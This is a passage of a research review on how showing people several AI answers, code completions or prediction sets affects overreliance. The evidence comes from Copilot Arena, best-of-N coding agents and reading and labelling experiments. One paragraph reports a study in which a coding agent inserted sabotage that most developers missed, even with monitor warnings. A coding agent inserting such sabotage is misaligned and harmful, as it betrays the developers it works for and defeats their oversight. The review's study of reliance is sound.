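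*Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a free Visual Studio Code extension of the same name that showed programmers alternatives without their having to ask. Chi, Chen and colleagues built it to find out which language models programmers prefer. When the programmer paused, the extension requested a completion from each of two models, drawn from a pool of ten that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It showed both completions in the editor, one above the other, in random order. The programmer could press Tab to accept the top one, Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing and accept neither. Completions were at most 20 lines long unless the user changed the limit.

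Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions and recorded 11,604 choices by 1,642 users, about seven choices each. The median time from the appearance of the completions to a choice was 7 seconds. An appendix to the paper breaks the choices down by position:

| | Top completion | Bottom completion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 86% | 14% |
| Median time to choose | 6 seconds | 9 seconds |
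| Took longer when the two completions were similar | No | Yes |

The random order makes the first row informative. Suppose that a user who judged only the code would prefer model A's completion to model B's with probability $q$. Model A's completion is on top half the time, so

$$P(\text{top chosen}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The top position would win half of the choices for any value of $q$, even if one model were far better, because the better model would be at the bottom as often as at the top. With 11,604 choices, chance could hardly move the share by more than a percentage point or two, so the excess over 50% must come from something about the top position.

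The identity of the model mattered much less. Chi and colleagues gave each model a strength $\beta$, fitted so that the probability of users choosing model $i$ over model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The strongest model, DeepSeek Coder, scored 0.07 and the weakest, GPT-4o mini, scored −0.15. These scores imply that users chose the strongest over the weakest about 55% of the time. Moving a completion from the bottom to the top raised its chance of being chosen from 14% to 86%.

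The position effect has several possible causes. Users may believe that the top completion is the better one, as the participant in the Copilot study did, or they may read it first and stop there. It was also easier to accept, because it took a single key, Tab, which programmers were used to pressing in other assistants. Since the top completion was always accepted with Tab, the data cannot separate the effect of position from that of the key.

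The 86% figure may also be somewhat too high. The extension showed only one completion if the two models produced identical code or if one model returned nothing. The paper does not explain whether accepting a single completion counted as choosing the top one. But even if a third of all choices were single completions counted this way, 79% of the remaining choices would still have gone to the top completion.

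### Did users read both completions?

Chi and colleagues think users considered both completions instead of accepting one immediately, because the median choice took 7 seconds. They also consider the 6 seconds users took to choose the top completion too long for an automatic keystroke. However, a programmer could easily spend 6 seconds reading the top completion alone.

Users chose the bottom completion 14% of the time. If some users took the top completion without looking at the other, while the rest compared the two and judged only the code, those who compared would pick the bottom one half the time. Comparisons would then account for 28% of all choices, and the other 72% would involve no comparison. The real split could be quite different, because users might glance at both completions and take the top one unless the bottom one is clearly better. That would be sensible if most pairs are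 about equally good.

The last row of the table is a better clue. Users who picked the bottom completion took longer when it closely resembled the top one, as expected if they were looking for small differences. When users picked the top completion, similarity didn't affect their time. Chi and colleagues conclude that users did not deliberate longer in those cases, which fits poorly with their claim that users considered both completions. But a user who saw at a glance that the two were nearly the same might also have taken the top one without further thought, so this is not proof.

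A year later, several of the same researchers were more cautious. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested whether language models can predict which code developers prefer, partly with data from Copilot Arena. From that data, they kept only the cases in which the user had accepted the second completion, because users may accept the first with minimal comparison and never properly inspect the alternative. They therefore excluded the large majority of choices as unreliable evidence of a preference. This was a precaution rather than a finding, since neither study recorded where users looked.

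The choices they kept seem to reflect real differences in the code. In a sample of 30 pairs, a majority of other human judges agreed with the user's choice 83% of the time. There is no such figure for choices of the top completion.

Even users who compare completions may not be checking whether the code works. Mittal and colleagues found that developers gave more weight than language model judges did to clear and explicit code, and less to whether its logic matched the task. In one example, both completions were meant to calculate, for each day, how long a share price had stayed at or below that day's price. The user picked the version that spelled out the result for the first day, while five of eight language models preferred the more compact one. Readability is a good reason to choose between two correct completions, but it could mislead users when one is faulty.

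### What the logs leave out

Copilot Arena cannot show whether a second completion reduces automation bias, because it had no comparison group that saw only single suggestions. The extension did show one completion when both models wrote identical code, but those cases are not a fair comparison. Two models are most likely to write identical code when the code is easy, so users may have had good reason to accept it.

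The researchers also had no record of whether the accepted code was correct, so they could not calculate overreliance or underreliance. They suggest that future versions could track how long accepted code stays in the file. That would help, although faulty code can stay there for a long time if nobody notices the fault.

Users accepted well under 1% of the completions the extension served, but that doesn't mean they were sceptical. The extension produced completions automatically after a half-second pause, whether or not the programmer wanted help, and people accepted fewer when the models were slow. Many of the rejections probably came from programmers who just kept typing.

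The logs show that showing people a second candidate is not enough to make them choose it, even when it is just as likely to be better. People can treat the top item as a default even in a list of two, both short enough to read in seconds.

### Rival attempts by coding agents

Completions of a few lines are now a smaller part of the work. Programmers increasingly give a whole task to a coding agent, which edits files, runs the tests and returns a finished change. Several tools can attempt the same task more than once and let the user choose between the results, which their makers usually call "best of N".

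OpenAI added a feature that offers several code options per task to its coding agent, Codex, in June 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*. The company's announcement, quoted by a user in *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*, presents the feature as a quick way to explore possible solutions and pick the best. In the coding tool Cursor, a command gives the same task to several models, each working in its own copy of the project. According to Cursor's documentation, the command only compares the results, and nothing enters the user's main copy until the user picks a winner. Emdash's *Best of N* describes a similar feature that can run agents from different companies against each other. In the version described in Mux's *Best of N*, the user does not have to choose, because a parent agent combines the attempts into a single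 answer.

| Tool | Attempts | Who compares them |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Up to four agents on the same task | The user |
| Cursor | One agent for each model the user names | A parent agent comments, then the user picks |
| Emdash | Agents from several companies, or several copies of one | The user |
| Mux | As many agents as the user requests | A parent agent, which writes the final answer |

These are also whole-completion alternatives, but they are much longer and take correspondingly more effort to compare. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from earlier work of 20 to 40 lines of code a minute for a focused reader. At that speed, reading four attempts of 200 lines each would take 20 to 40 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for one.

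The display does not always make comparison easier. *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026) gives an example in which Codex makes three attempts to fix a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of events. The user then enters a separate command to see the changes made by each attempt. Like the IBM engineers with five translations in separate files, this user has to find the differences unaided. Visual work is easier to compare. In the talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill*, Gomes (2026), an engineer at Cursor, describes users previewing several versions of a web page and choosing the one they like, though a preview reveals little about how the page handles passwords.

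### Letting another model choose

Some tools save the user this effort by adding a recommendation. When Cursor introduced the feature in October 2025, a model put a thumbs-up beside the attempt it rated best. In the newer version that Gomes describes, the parent agent can criticise and grade the attempts, preferably in a table, and the user can ask it to combine the best parts of two. Some programmers set up something similar themselves. In *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a Codex user describes requesting four versions of a change, pasting them into GPT-5 and asking which best fits the original request.

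When a judge gives one of four candidates a thumbs-up, the user effectively has a single suggestion again, and can accept the judge's verdict as uncritically as they would have accepted the code. A good judge could still improve the final code, but not by making the programmer check more carefully.

Mittal and colleagues found some reason for caution about such judges. Across code completion, code editing and chat, the best of 13 models matched developers' preferences only 6 to 18 percentage points more often than chance. Order also affected the models' verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4's scores imply that it changed its verdict on nearly a fifth of the pairs of completions when the researchers swapped the two. However, the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the test measured agreement with developers' preferences rather than the ability to spot faulty code. A current model that can run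 the tests on each attempt has much more evidence to judge by.

A search found no studies of how developers choose among rival attempts, so it is unknown whether developers who get three attempts accept fewer faulty changes than those who get one, or how often they just take the first. On their pages, the toolmakers promote the feature as a way to get better code but give no figures on how users choose. Usage data would be hard to interpret anyway. Cursor recommends the command for hard changes, so the people who use it likely face more difficult tasks, and Gomes describes those who run agents in parallel as an advanced subset of users.

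### Parallel work on different tasks

Research on "parallel" agents bears on this question only when the agents attempt the same task and so produce alternatives. A programmer might have three agents fix the same bug and keep the best fix. But if one agent fixes the bug while a second writes tests and a third adds a feature, each task has a single candidate, and the programmer has more code to review but no alternatives to compare. Many tools support both arrangements. OpenAI's *Codex web*, for example, describes Codex working in the background on many tasks at once.

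Long and colleagues studied the second arrangement. They first interviewed 14 developers at their research organisation who regularly ran several agents. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with agents running in parallel, 49% with a single agent and 6% without AI. They typically ran three at a time, often starting another agent while they waited for the first. All 14 found that keeping track took effort. One, who said "I'm not looking at code," relied on the agents' written notes to recover the state of each task.

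The researchers then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that helps developers divide up work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers used it on one project and worked without it on another. They had 20 minutes and six small tasks for each project.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
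| Most agents running at once | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Developers got more done with the tool, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment provides no evidence on automation bias, because participants did not have to review the code or merge it into the project. It also did not include rival attempts at the same task. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) is even less relevant to the question. It studies agents that split the work of building one program and scores the result with hidden tests, and no developer chooses between versions.

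Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code. The most common reason for failure, at 67%, was that developers had barely reviewed the code. A second attempt from an honest agent would not have contained the sabotage, so comparing the two could have exposed it, but only to a developer willing to read both.

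## One, two or three AI answers: a reading experiment with 252 people

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) randomised whether people saw one, two or three short AI answers to a factual question. The answers were in prose instead of code, and they sometimes contradicted each other. Randomising the number of answers let the researchers estimate what the same people would have done with a single one, which logs of programmers' choices cannot show. They also recorded what people believed beforehand, so they could count how often the AI changed someone's mind, for better or worse.

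### One question and fourteen sets of passages

The question was which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The answer is the United Kingdom, but only about 20% of people in a pilot knew or guessed it. Lee and colleagues asked ChatGPT repeatedly until they had one passage with the right answer and one that named Germany. They then edited each passage into a single paragraph of at most 180 words, so that both made the same points. For instance, both credit universities and research institutions, but one describes British institutions and the other German ones. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase each passage to get three correct versions and three incorrect ones.

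Lee and colleagues had each person read one, two or three passages, each either correct (O) or incorrect (X). There are two possible sets of one passage (O and X), four of two (OO, OX, XO and XX) and eight of three. They gave each of the 14 sets to 18 people recruited online, so 36 people read one passage, 72 read two and 144 read three.

Before reading, participants gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. Afterwards, they answered three questions without looking anything up. One asked for the main answer, one for a detail that varied by country, and one for a detail that was the same in every passage. They also rated the AI's capacity from 1 to 7.

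In the paper, "comprehension" means the share of questions answered correctly, which measures accuracy as much as understanding. Only the United Kingdom counted as the correct main answer, so someone who perfectly understood a single passage about Germany would get that question wrong.

### Lower ratings, but no clear gain in accuracy

Participants rated the AI lower when its passages contradicted each other. In a regression that adjusted for factors such as age and prior confidence, inconsistency lowered the rating by 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23) and raised comprehension by 0.13 (0.07 to 0.20). When the researchers analysed the two-passage and three-passage conditions separately, ratings fell in both, but comprehension rose significantly only with two passages (by 0.11).

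Lee and colleagues suggest that a contradiction between two passages made people read more carefully, but that three passages were too many to compare closely. One participant who saw a contradictory pair said the different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying".

However, the gain in comprehension may come from the way the researchers set up the regression. Besides inconsistency, they list variables for sets in which a third, half, two-thirds or all of the passages were correct. Passages contradict each other exactly when the correct share is a third, half or two-thirds, so

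$$\text{inconsistent} = \text{third correct} + \text{half correct} + \text{two-thirds correct}$$

where each term is 1 if it applies to the set and 0 if not. When one variable is the exact sum of others, a regression cannot isolate its effect, and any figure that the software returns depends on an arbitrary split between them. The analysis of pairs has the same problem, because a contradictory pair is always half correct. The analysis of three passages avoids it, and that analysis showed no gain.

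The plain averages are easier to trust because half of the passages were correct in both the contradictory and the consistent sets. Ratings were lower for contradictory sets, but comprehension was about the same. Contradictions probably lowered people's opinion of the AI, but there is little reason to think they made people more accurate.

The order of the passages also affected scores. People scored a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the main question when the first passage was wrong, which is similar to the advantage of the top completion in Copilot Arena.

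### Following the AI, right or wrong

Lee and colleagues measured reliance by the switch fraction, the share of people who drop their own answer for the AI's when the two differ. When three passages disagreed, the researchers counted the majority answer as the AI's.

| Passages | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one |
|---|---|---|
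| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When people read two or three passages that agreed, 40 of 42 switched to the AI's answer, including 15 of the 16 who had been right beforehand. When they read three that disagreed, 38 of 54 switched. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .003, Fisher's exact test), but the evidence is weaker among people who read three passages (19 of 21 against 38 of 54, p = .08).

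People followed the AI less when it contradicted itself, and the drop was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. The share who switched to a correct answer fell from 96% to 71%, and the share who switched to a wrong one fell from 94% to 69%. They became more sceptical in general, as in the middle row of the first section's table, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

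But the counts are too small for a firm conclusion. Only 16 people had a correct answer and faced a wrong majority, and their true switch rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%. The gap between the two rates for contradictory sets could exceed 20 percentage points in either direction. All 252 people also answered the same question, so the results may depend on how plausible Germany seems as an answer.

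Participants' explanations fit the pattern. One was confident that the answer was Germany because it "came out twice out of the three passages". Others chose the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, or that agreed with what they already thought. The researchers had matched the passages point for point, so logic and fluency could hardly have shown which one was right.

The table leaves out the 36 people who read one correct and one incorrect passage, because a pair that disagrees has no majority. The paper favours showing two answers over three, but it does not measure reliance when the two answers conflict. It also cannot show whether repetition strengthens automation bias, because 14 of 15 people had already switched after a single passage, which left almost no room for an increase.

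### How three answers could cause distrust of a good model

Half of the passages in the experiment were wrong. Lee and colleagues estimated what would happen with more accurate models by resampling their participants, drawing more often on people who had read correct passages. They simulated accuracies from 50% to 98%.

At every accuracy level, people who read two passages rated the AI lower than people who read one, but the gap shrank as the model became more accurate and the two passages disagreed less often. Reading three passages lowered ratings by about the same amount at every level. Reading two passages improved comprehension at every level. Reading three reduced it, except near 100% accuracy, where it had no effect. The paper recommends showing one answer if the model is more than 90% accurate and two if it is less accurate.

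A simple calculation shows how three answers could cause needless distrust. Suppose each answer is right with probability $a$, independently of the others, and there is only one plausible wrong answer. Two answers then disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$ and three with probability $3a(1-a)$. For a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 18% and 27%, so people see more contradictions with three answers even though the model is the same. When three answers do disagree,

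$$P(\text{majority right}) = \frac{3a^2(1-a)}{3a^2(1-a) + 3a(1-a)^2} = a$$

The majority is therefore right 90% of the time, as often as a single answer. Yet 93% of people in the experiment switched to the AI's answer when they saw only one, while 70% switched to the majority answer when the answers disagreed. With a good model, people who react this way would reject many correct answers that they would have accepted if they had seen only one.

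Some extra doubt may still be reasonable, because a model is likely to give conflicting answers more often on hard questions, where even the majority answer is less reliable.

The simulation is weak evidence about accurate models. At 98% accuracy, about 94% of sets of three would contain only correct passages, so the result depends mostly on the 18 people who read such a set, and resampling their responses many times adds no information. These people also don't seem to have acted on any distrust, since 11 of the 12 who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's answer.

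### Contradictions within a single answer

Later experiments used answers that contradict themselves. They have larger samples and more questions, and they can show whether the answers people doubt are the incorrect ones, but they do not test the effect of the number of candidates.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Some grew more confident after ChatGPT repeated an answer and less confident after it changed one. But when participants repeated the tasks using follow-up prompts, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases.

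The researchers then gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
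| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced both overreliance and underreliance, which is what advocates of showing alternatives hope to achieve. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but people opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

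Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002).

The experiment cannot show whether this apparent scepticism is useful, because it included no right answers with contradictory explanations, which people might also have rejected. The contradictory and consistent explanations also concerned different questions, which may account for part of the gap. And the contradictions were unusually helpful, since a reader could work out the right answer about Brazil from the two figures.

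Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, reused the questions with 604 people who rarely or only occasionally used language models, and added the missing condition, in which right answers came with contradictory explanations. Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with consistent and contradictory explanations, in equal numbers. Agreement fell from 85% with consistent explanations to 62% with contradictory ones, but accuracy stayed at 45% (p = .90).

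These figures allow a rough estimate of both error rates. Because half of the answers were right,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) + 1 - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})\right]$$

and overall agreement is the average of the same two acceptance rates. Solving for them gives:

| Explanation | Overreliance | Underreliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 90% | 20% | 45% |
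| Contradictory | 67% | 43% | 45% |

Overreliance fell by about 23 percentage points and underreliance rose by the same amount. Lee and colleagues' counts show the same pattern in a much smaller sample. Participants evidently noticed the contradictions. They spent 77 seconds on a contradictory answer, compared with 57 on a consistent one, and wanted to ask a follow-up question about twice as often. But they had no sources to consult, so their doubts did not lead them to the right answer.

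Chen and colleagues also tested whether short videos about AI change how much people rely on it. The videos had no significant effect on overall agreement. People who had watched a video that presented language models as machines agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers, but they agreed with the consistent answers nearly as often as any other group did.

Even general scepticism can be useful if a model contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues made contradictions equally common in right and wrong answers, and Lee and colleagues used as many wrong majorities as right ones, so participants could not use disagreement to decide whether to follow the AI. In Kim and colleagues' study, only wrong answers had contradictory explanations. If that were typical, people who doubted every contradictory answer would mostly reject wrong ones, even if they could not tell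 from the content which were wrong. But 24 explanations are far too few to establish how typical it is.

Disagreement can also leave people unable to decide. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs, found that unanimous advice led people to conform and rely on it too much. A minority opinion eased the pressure to conform, but sharply divided advice confused people and lowered both their accuracy and their confidence.

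Some people do not treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. In the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues, which showed people ten GPT-4 answers at once, one participant took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable. The majority answer could also mislead people. One logic puzzle asked which of three people has an elder brother. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, although the puzzle states that she is the oldest in her family.

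### From prose to code

Programmers can often settle a disagreement by running both functions on the same input. Lee and colleagues' readers had only the passages and their own knowledge, so even when they had good reason to doubt an answer, they could not easily find the right one. This is a reason to expect better results with code, but only if programmers run the suggestions. In the TiCoder experiment, people who could run five suggestions still made the correct decision only 40% of the time.

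Disagreement is much easier to see in prose than in code. Lee and colleagues' passages named the country first and gave the supporting details afterwards. Before the experiment, the researchers compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers and found differences in the main answer, in the content and amount of supporting detail, and in wording. Wording differed most often, but the researchers tested contradictory main answers because they expected these to affect people most.

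Two forty-line functions may differ only in their variable names and in a single comparison, where one uses "<" and the other uses "<=". A programmer who misses the different comparison will think the functions agree. That programmer will probably do what nearly all participants did when the passages agreed, which was to follow them.

The switch fraction also requires people to have an answer of their own. Someone who asks an assistant for a function usually hasn't written one, so they have no earlier answer to keep when the suggestions conflict. Answering first may have made the readers in the experiment more willing to resist the AI, though Lee and colleagues say the effect of this step is unclear. Programmers might therefore side with the majority more often than these readers did. If they distrust every suggestion, they have to write the code themselves, which takes far more effort than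 keeping an answer about Nobel prizes.

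## Second opinions, prediction sets and rival designs: evidence from other tasks

Lee and colleagues' reading experiment produced too few decisions to compare overreliance and underreliance precisely. Simpler tasks, such as sorting film reviews or labelling photos, let researchers collect thousands of decisions with known answers.

### A second opinion beside the AI's recommendation

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people recruited online to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI recommended an answer for each review and was correct on 15 of them. In the first of three experiments, 428 people saw either the recommendation alone or the recommendation with a second opinion from a peer who had judged the same reviews without AI. The researchers chose three groups of peers according to how often the peers agreed with the AI.

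| Peer agreed with the AI | Peer was right | Peer disagreed when the AI was right | Peer disagreed when the AI was wrong | Fall in overreliance | Rise in underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 72% | 18% | 40% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 42% | 69% | 73% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The last two columns show the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and people who saw no second opinion. The peers' accuracy is calculated from the agreement rates in the paper.

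All three kinds of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. With the peers who agreed most often, overreliance fell by 12 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.

Only those peers gave a useful warning, since they disagreed more than twice as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The others disagreed almost as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so participants would have done best to ignore them, but didn't. The paper's regression implies that a typical participant followed a correct recommendation about 87% of the time without a second opinion and about 70% of the time when a peer disagreed, whichever group the peer came from. For wrong recommendations, the figure fell from 79% to about 55%.

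Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how good the AI is. If it is right with probability $a$, and the two error rates change by 12 and 6 points, then

$$\text{Change in accuracy} = 12(1-a) - 6a$$

This is zero when the AI is right two-thirds of the time. At 75% accuracy, as in the experiment, people lose 1.5 points, and at 95% they would lose about 5. Lu and colleagues also warn that second opinions are more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate. The loss at 95% may be smaller, though, because two good advisers would disagree less often than these did.

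A serious weakness of the experiment is that most participants must have skimmed the reviews and relied on the advice. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, but the median participant finished all 20 in 176 seconds, which would require reading more than 1,900 words a minute. The experiment is therefore a fair model of a hurried programmer, but a poor test of whether disagreement makes people examine the evidence. The main statistical tests also treated all 8,560 decisions as independent, although each person made 20 of them, so their p-values are too small. The regression does account for repeated decisions by the same person.

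### Does the source matter, and does it help to wait for a request?

The second experiment, with 516 people, reused the earlier human judgments as second opinions, but some participants believed they came from another AI model and others believed they came from a person. The supposed source made no significant difference to reliance. However, two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than people without them. In one of these two groups, the second opinions supposedly came from an AI that usually agreed with the first one, which is the arrangement most like a coding tool that shows several candidates. Underreliance rose in that group, and overreliance did not fall significantly.

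In the third experiment, with 336 people, the second opinion appeared only when someone pressed a button. Lu and colleagues hoped that people would press it mainly when the AI was wrong. Across everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose significantly, and the fall in overreliance was not significant. Only about a third of those people ever pressed it, and those who did were only slightly more likely to press it when the AI was wrong than when it was right (51% against 47% when the second opinions came from peers who usually agreed with the AI).

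The paper's more promising result comes from 31 people who requested at least one opinion from those peers. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no button. Overreliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches (p = .009), and underreliance did not rise significantly. But this was an exploratory analysis of a small group, and matching on age, education and similar traits may not account for whatever led people to ask. Among the 44 people who requested opinions from the peers who usually disagreed with the AI, underreliance rose too. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for offering alternatives on request.

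### When several AIs agree

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, people did not follow the AI more when a second opinion agreed with it. But people who saw only the AI's recommendation already followed it most of the time, which left little room for an increase. The experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* was better suited to detecting an increase, because participants gave their own answer before seeing any advice.

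In the experiment, 260 people in Japan got advice on 50 cases from one, three or five AIs, with the number assigned at random. Some people predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, some whether a defendant would reoffend, and some whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations. The table covers only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's or, with three AIs, from the majority's.

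| | One AI | Three that agreed | Three that disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: switched to a right answer | 59% | 90% | 46% |
| Income: switched to a wrong answer | 51% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending: switched to a right answer | 36% | 54% | 31% |
| Reoffending: switched to a wrong answer | 27% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating: switched to a right answer | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| Dating: switched to a wrong answer | 44% | 68% | 35% |

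On all three tasks, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one far more often when three AIs agreed on the wrong answer than when a single AI recommended it. One participant explained that, after the AIs repeatedly disagreed with them, "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Agreement also made people more likely to accept correct advice, so it increased reliance in general.

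These comparisons are only partly controlled. The researchers randomised the number of AIs but not whether they agreed, and three models are more likely to agree on some cases than on others. The columns therefore cover different mixes of cases. The single-AI column, for example, includes both cases where other models would have agreed and cases where they would not.

People switched to the majority answer less often when five AIs split four to one than when all five agreed, and the difference was significant on two of the three tasks. Their final answers were more accurate than their first ones after a four-to-one split, but not significantly so after a three-to-two split.

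Averaged over all cases, the number of AIs had little effect on reliance. People made more accurate decisions with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but five AIs did not significantly improve on one. The gain with three may have come from following the majority rather than from better judgment. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. These models shared training data, so the majority's advantage was probably smaller.

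Another 88 people saw three AIs with faces, names and a conversational tone, and relied on them no more than other participants relied on the plain version. This suggests that presenting code suggestions as the work of a team of agents would matter less than whether the suggestions agree.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that broke an AI's advice down by the type of data behind it and tested written explanations. Its figures imply that people followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice in one condition, and 77% and 64% in another. The paper concludes that the conditions changed how often people agreed with the AI, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Accuracy was still higher in the second condition because the advice was right three-quarters of the time. If a study reports only accuracy, a change in general willingness to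 follow the AI can therefore look like better judgment.

### Prediction sets

The number of alternatives can itself be informative if a tool shows more of them when it is less certain. A prediction set does this by listing every label that a model cannot rule out at a chosen error rate. The usual method, conformal prediction, guarantees that

$$P\left[\,y \in C(x)\,\right] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is its correct label, $C(x)$ is the set and $\alpha$ is the error rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

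To choose a cut-off, the tool runs the model on examples with known answers. Suppose it has 99 labelled photos, and the model gave the correct label a probability of at least 20% for 90 of them. The tool then uses 20% as the cut-off and includes every label that reaches it in the set for a new photo. If the model gives a new photo a 95% chance of being a mug, the set contains only "mug". If it gives another photo 45% for a bucket, 30% for a mug and 15% for a vase, the set contains "bucket" and "mug".

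The 90% guarantee holds on average over photos like those used to set the cut-off. Some kinds of photo may fall below 90%, and the guarantee can fail if the new photos are different, for example because they are blurred.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested prediction sets on three tasks: recognising an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a prediction set. The researchers set the error rate so that both kinds of list contained the correct label about equally often.

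People were more accurate with prediction sets than with three fixed labels on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels and helped most when they contained only one. Longer sets helped less. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with sets averaging 2.49 labels, 56.9% with sets averaging 2.77, and 55.4% with three fixed labels.

So part of the advantage came from withholding alternatives when the model was confident. The experiment had no group that always saw a single suggestion, and on two of the tasks the model's first choice was more accurate than people were with any kind of help. On the emotion task it was right 67.2% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting it. Cresswell and colleagues did not report overreliance and underreliance separately.

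### Lists with and without the right answer

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared a single suggestion with several. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of them had no help, a quarter saw the model's top prediction, a quarter saw its top ten, and a quarter saw a prediction set. Participants could also search for a label that was not on their list. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 images with blur, snow or frost so that the model made more mistakes.

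Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one prediction, 64% with ten and 66% with a prediction set. The three displays differed more on some kinds of image than they did overall.

| Images | Top prediction right | Right label among the top ten | No help | One prediction | Ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted, easy for the model | 100% | 100% | | 90% | 86% | 80% |
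| Undistorted, hard, average set of 8 | 40% | 100% | | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Distorted, hard, average set of 30 | 0% | 60% | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted, hard, average set of 91 | 10% | 20% | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

In the first row, the model's top prediction was always right. People who saw only that prediction chose the right label 90% of the time, and those who also saw other labels in a prediction set did so 80% of the time. In the third row, the top prediction was always wrong. Accuracy was 17% with that prediction alone, which was worse than with no help, and 45% with a prediction set. Alternatives thus reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but made people somewhat less accurate when the suggestion was right.

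Their benefit depended on the right label being in the list. In the last row, the top ten usually left it out, and people who saw ten predictions did worse than those who saw one and much worse than those who had no help, probably because a list of plausible labels discouraged them from looking elsewhere. Across the whole study, about 60% of people with a single prediction used the map of related labels to find a better match, compared with 23% of those with ten predictions and 28% of those with a prediction set.

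Longer sets also made the right label harder to find. For hard undistorted images, accuracy was 74% when the set averaged 8 labels and 53% when it averaged 52, although sets of both sizes contained the right label 90% of the time. But the images with longer sets were probably also harder to recognise. The top-one and top-ten lists showed the model's probabilities, and the prediction sets did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these probabilities may have helped people pick the right label from the top ten when the image was easy.

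The theory behind prediction sets also doesn't define how a person should best use one, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. If a set contains "bucket" and "mug", the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

### Three designs instead of one

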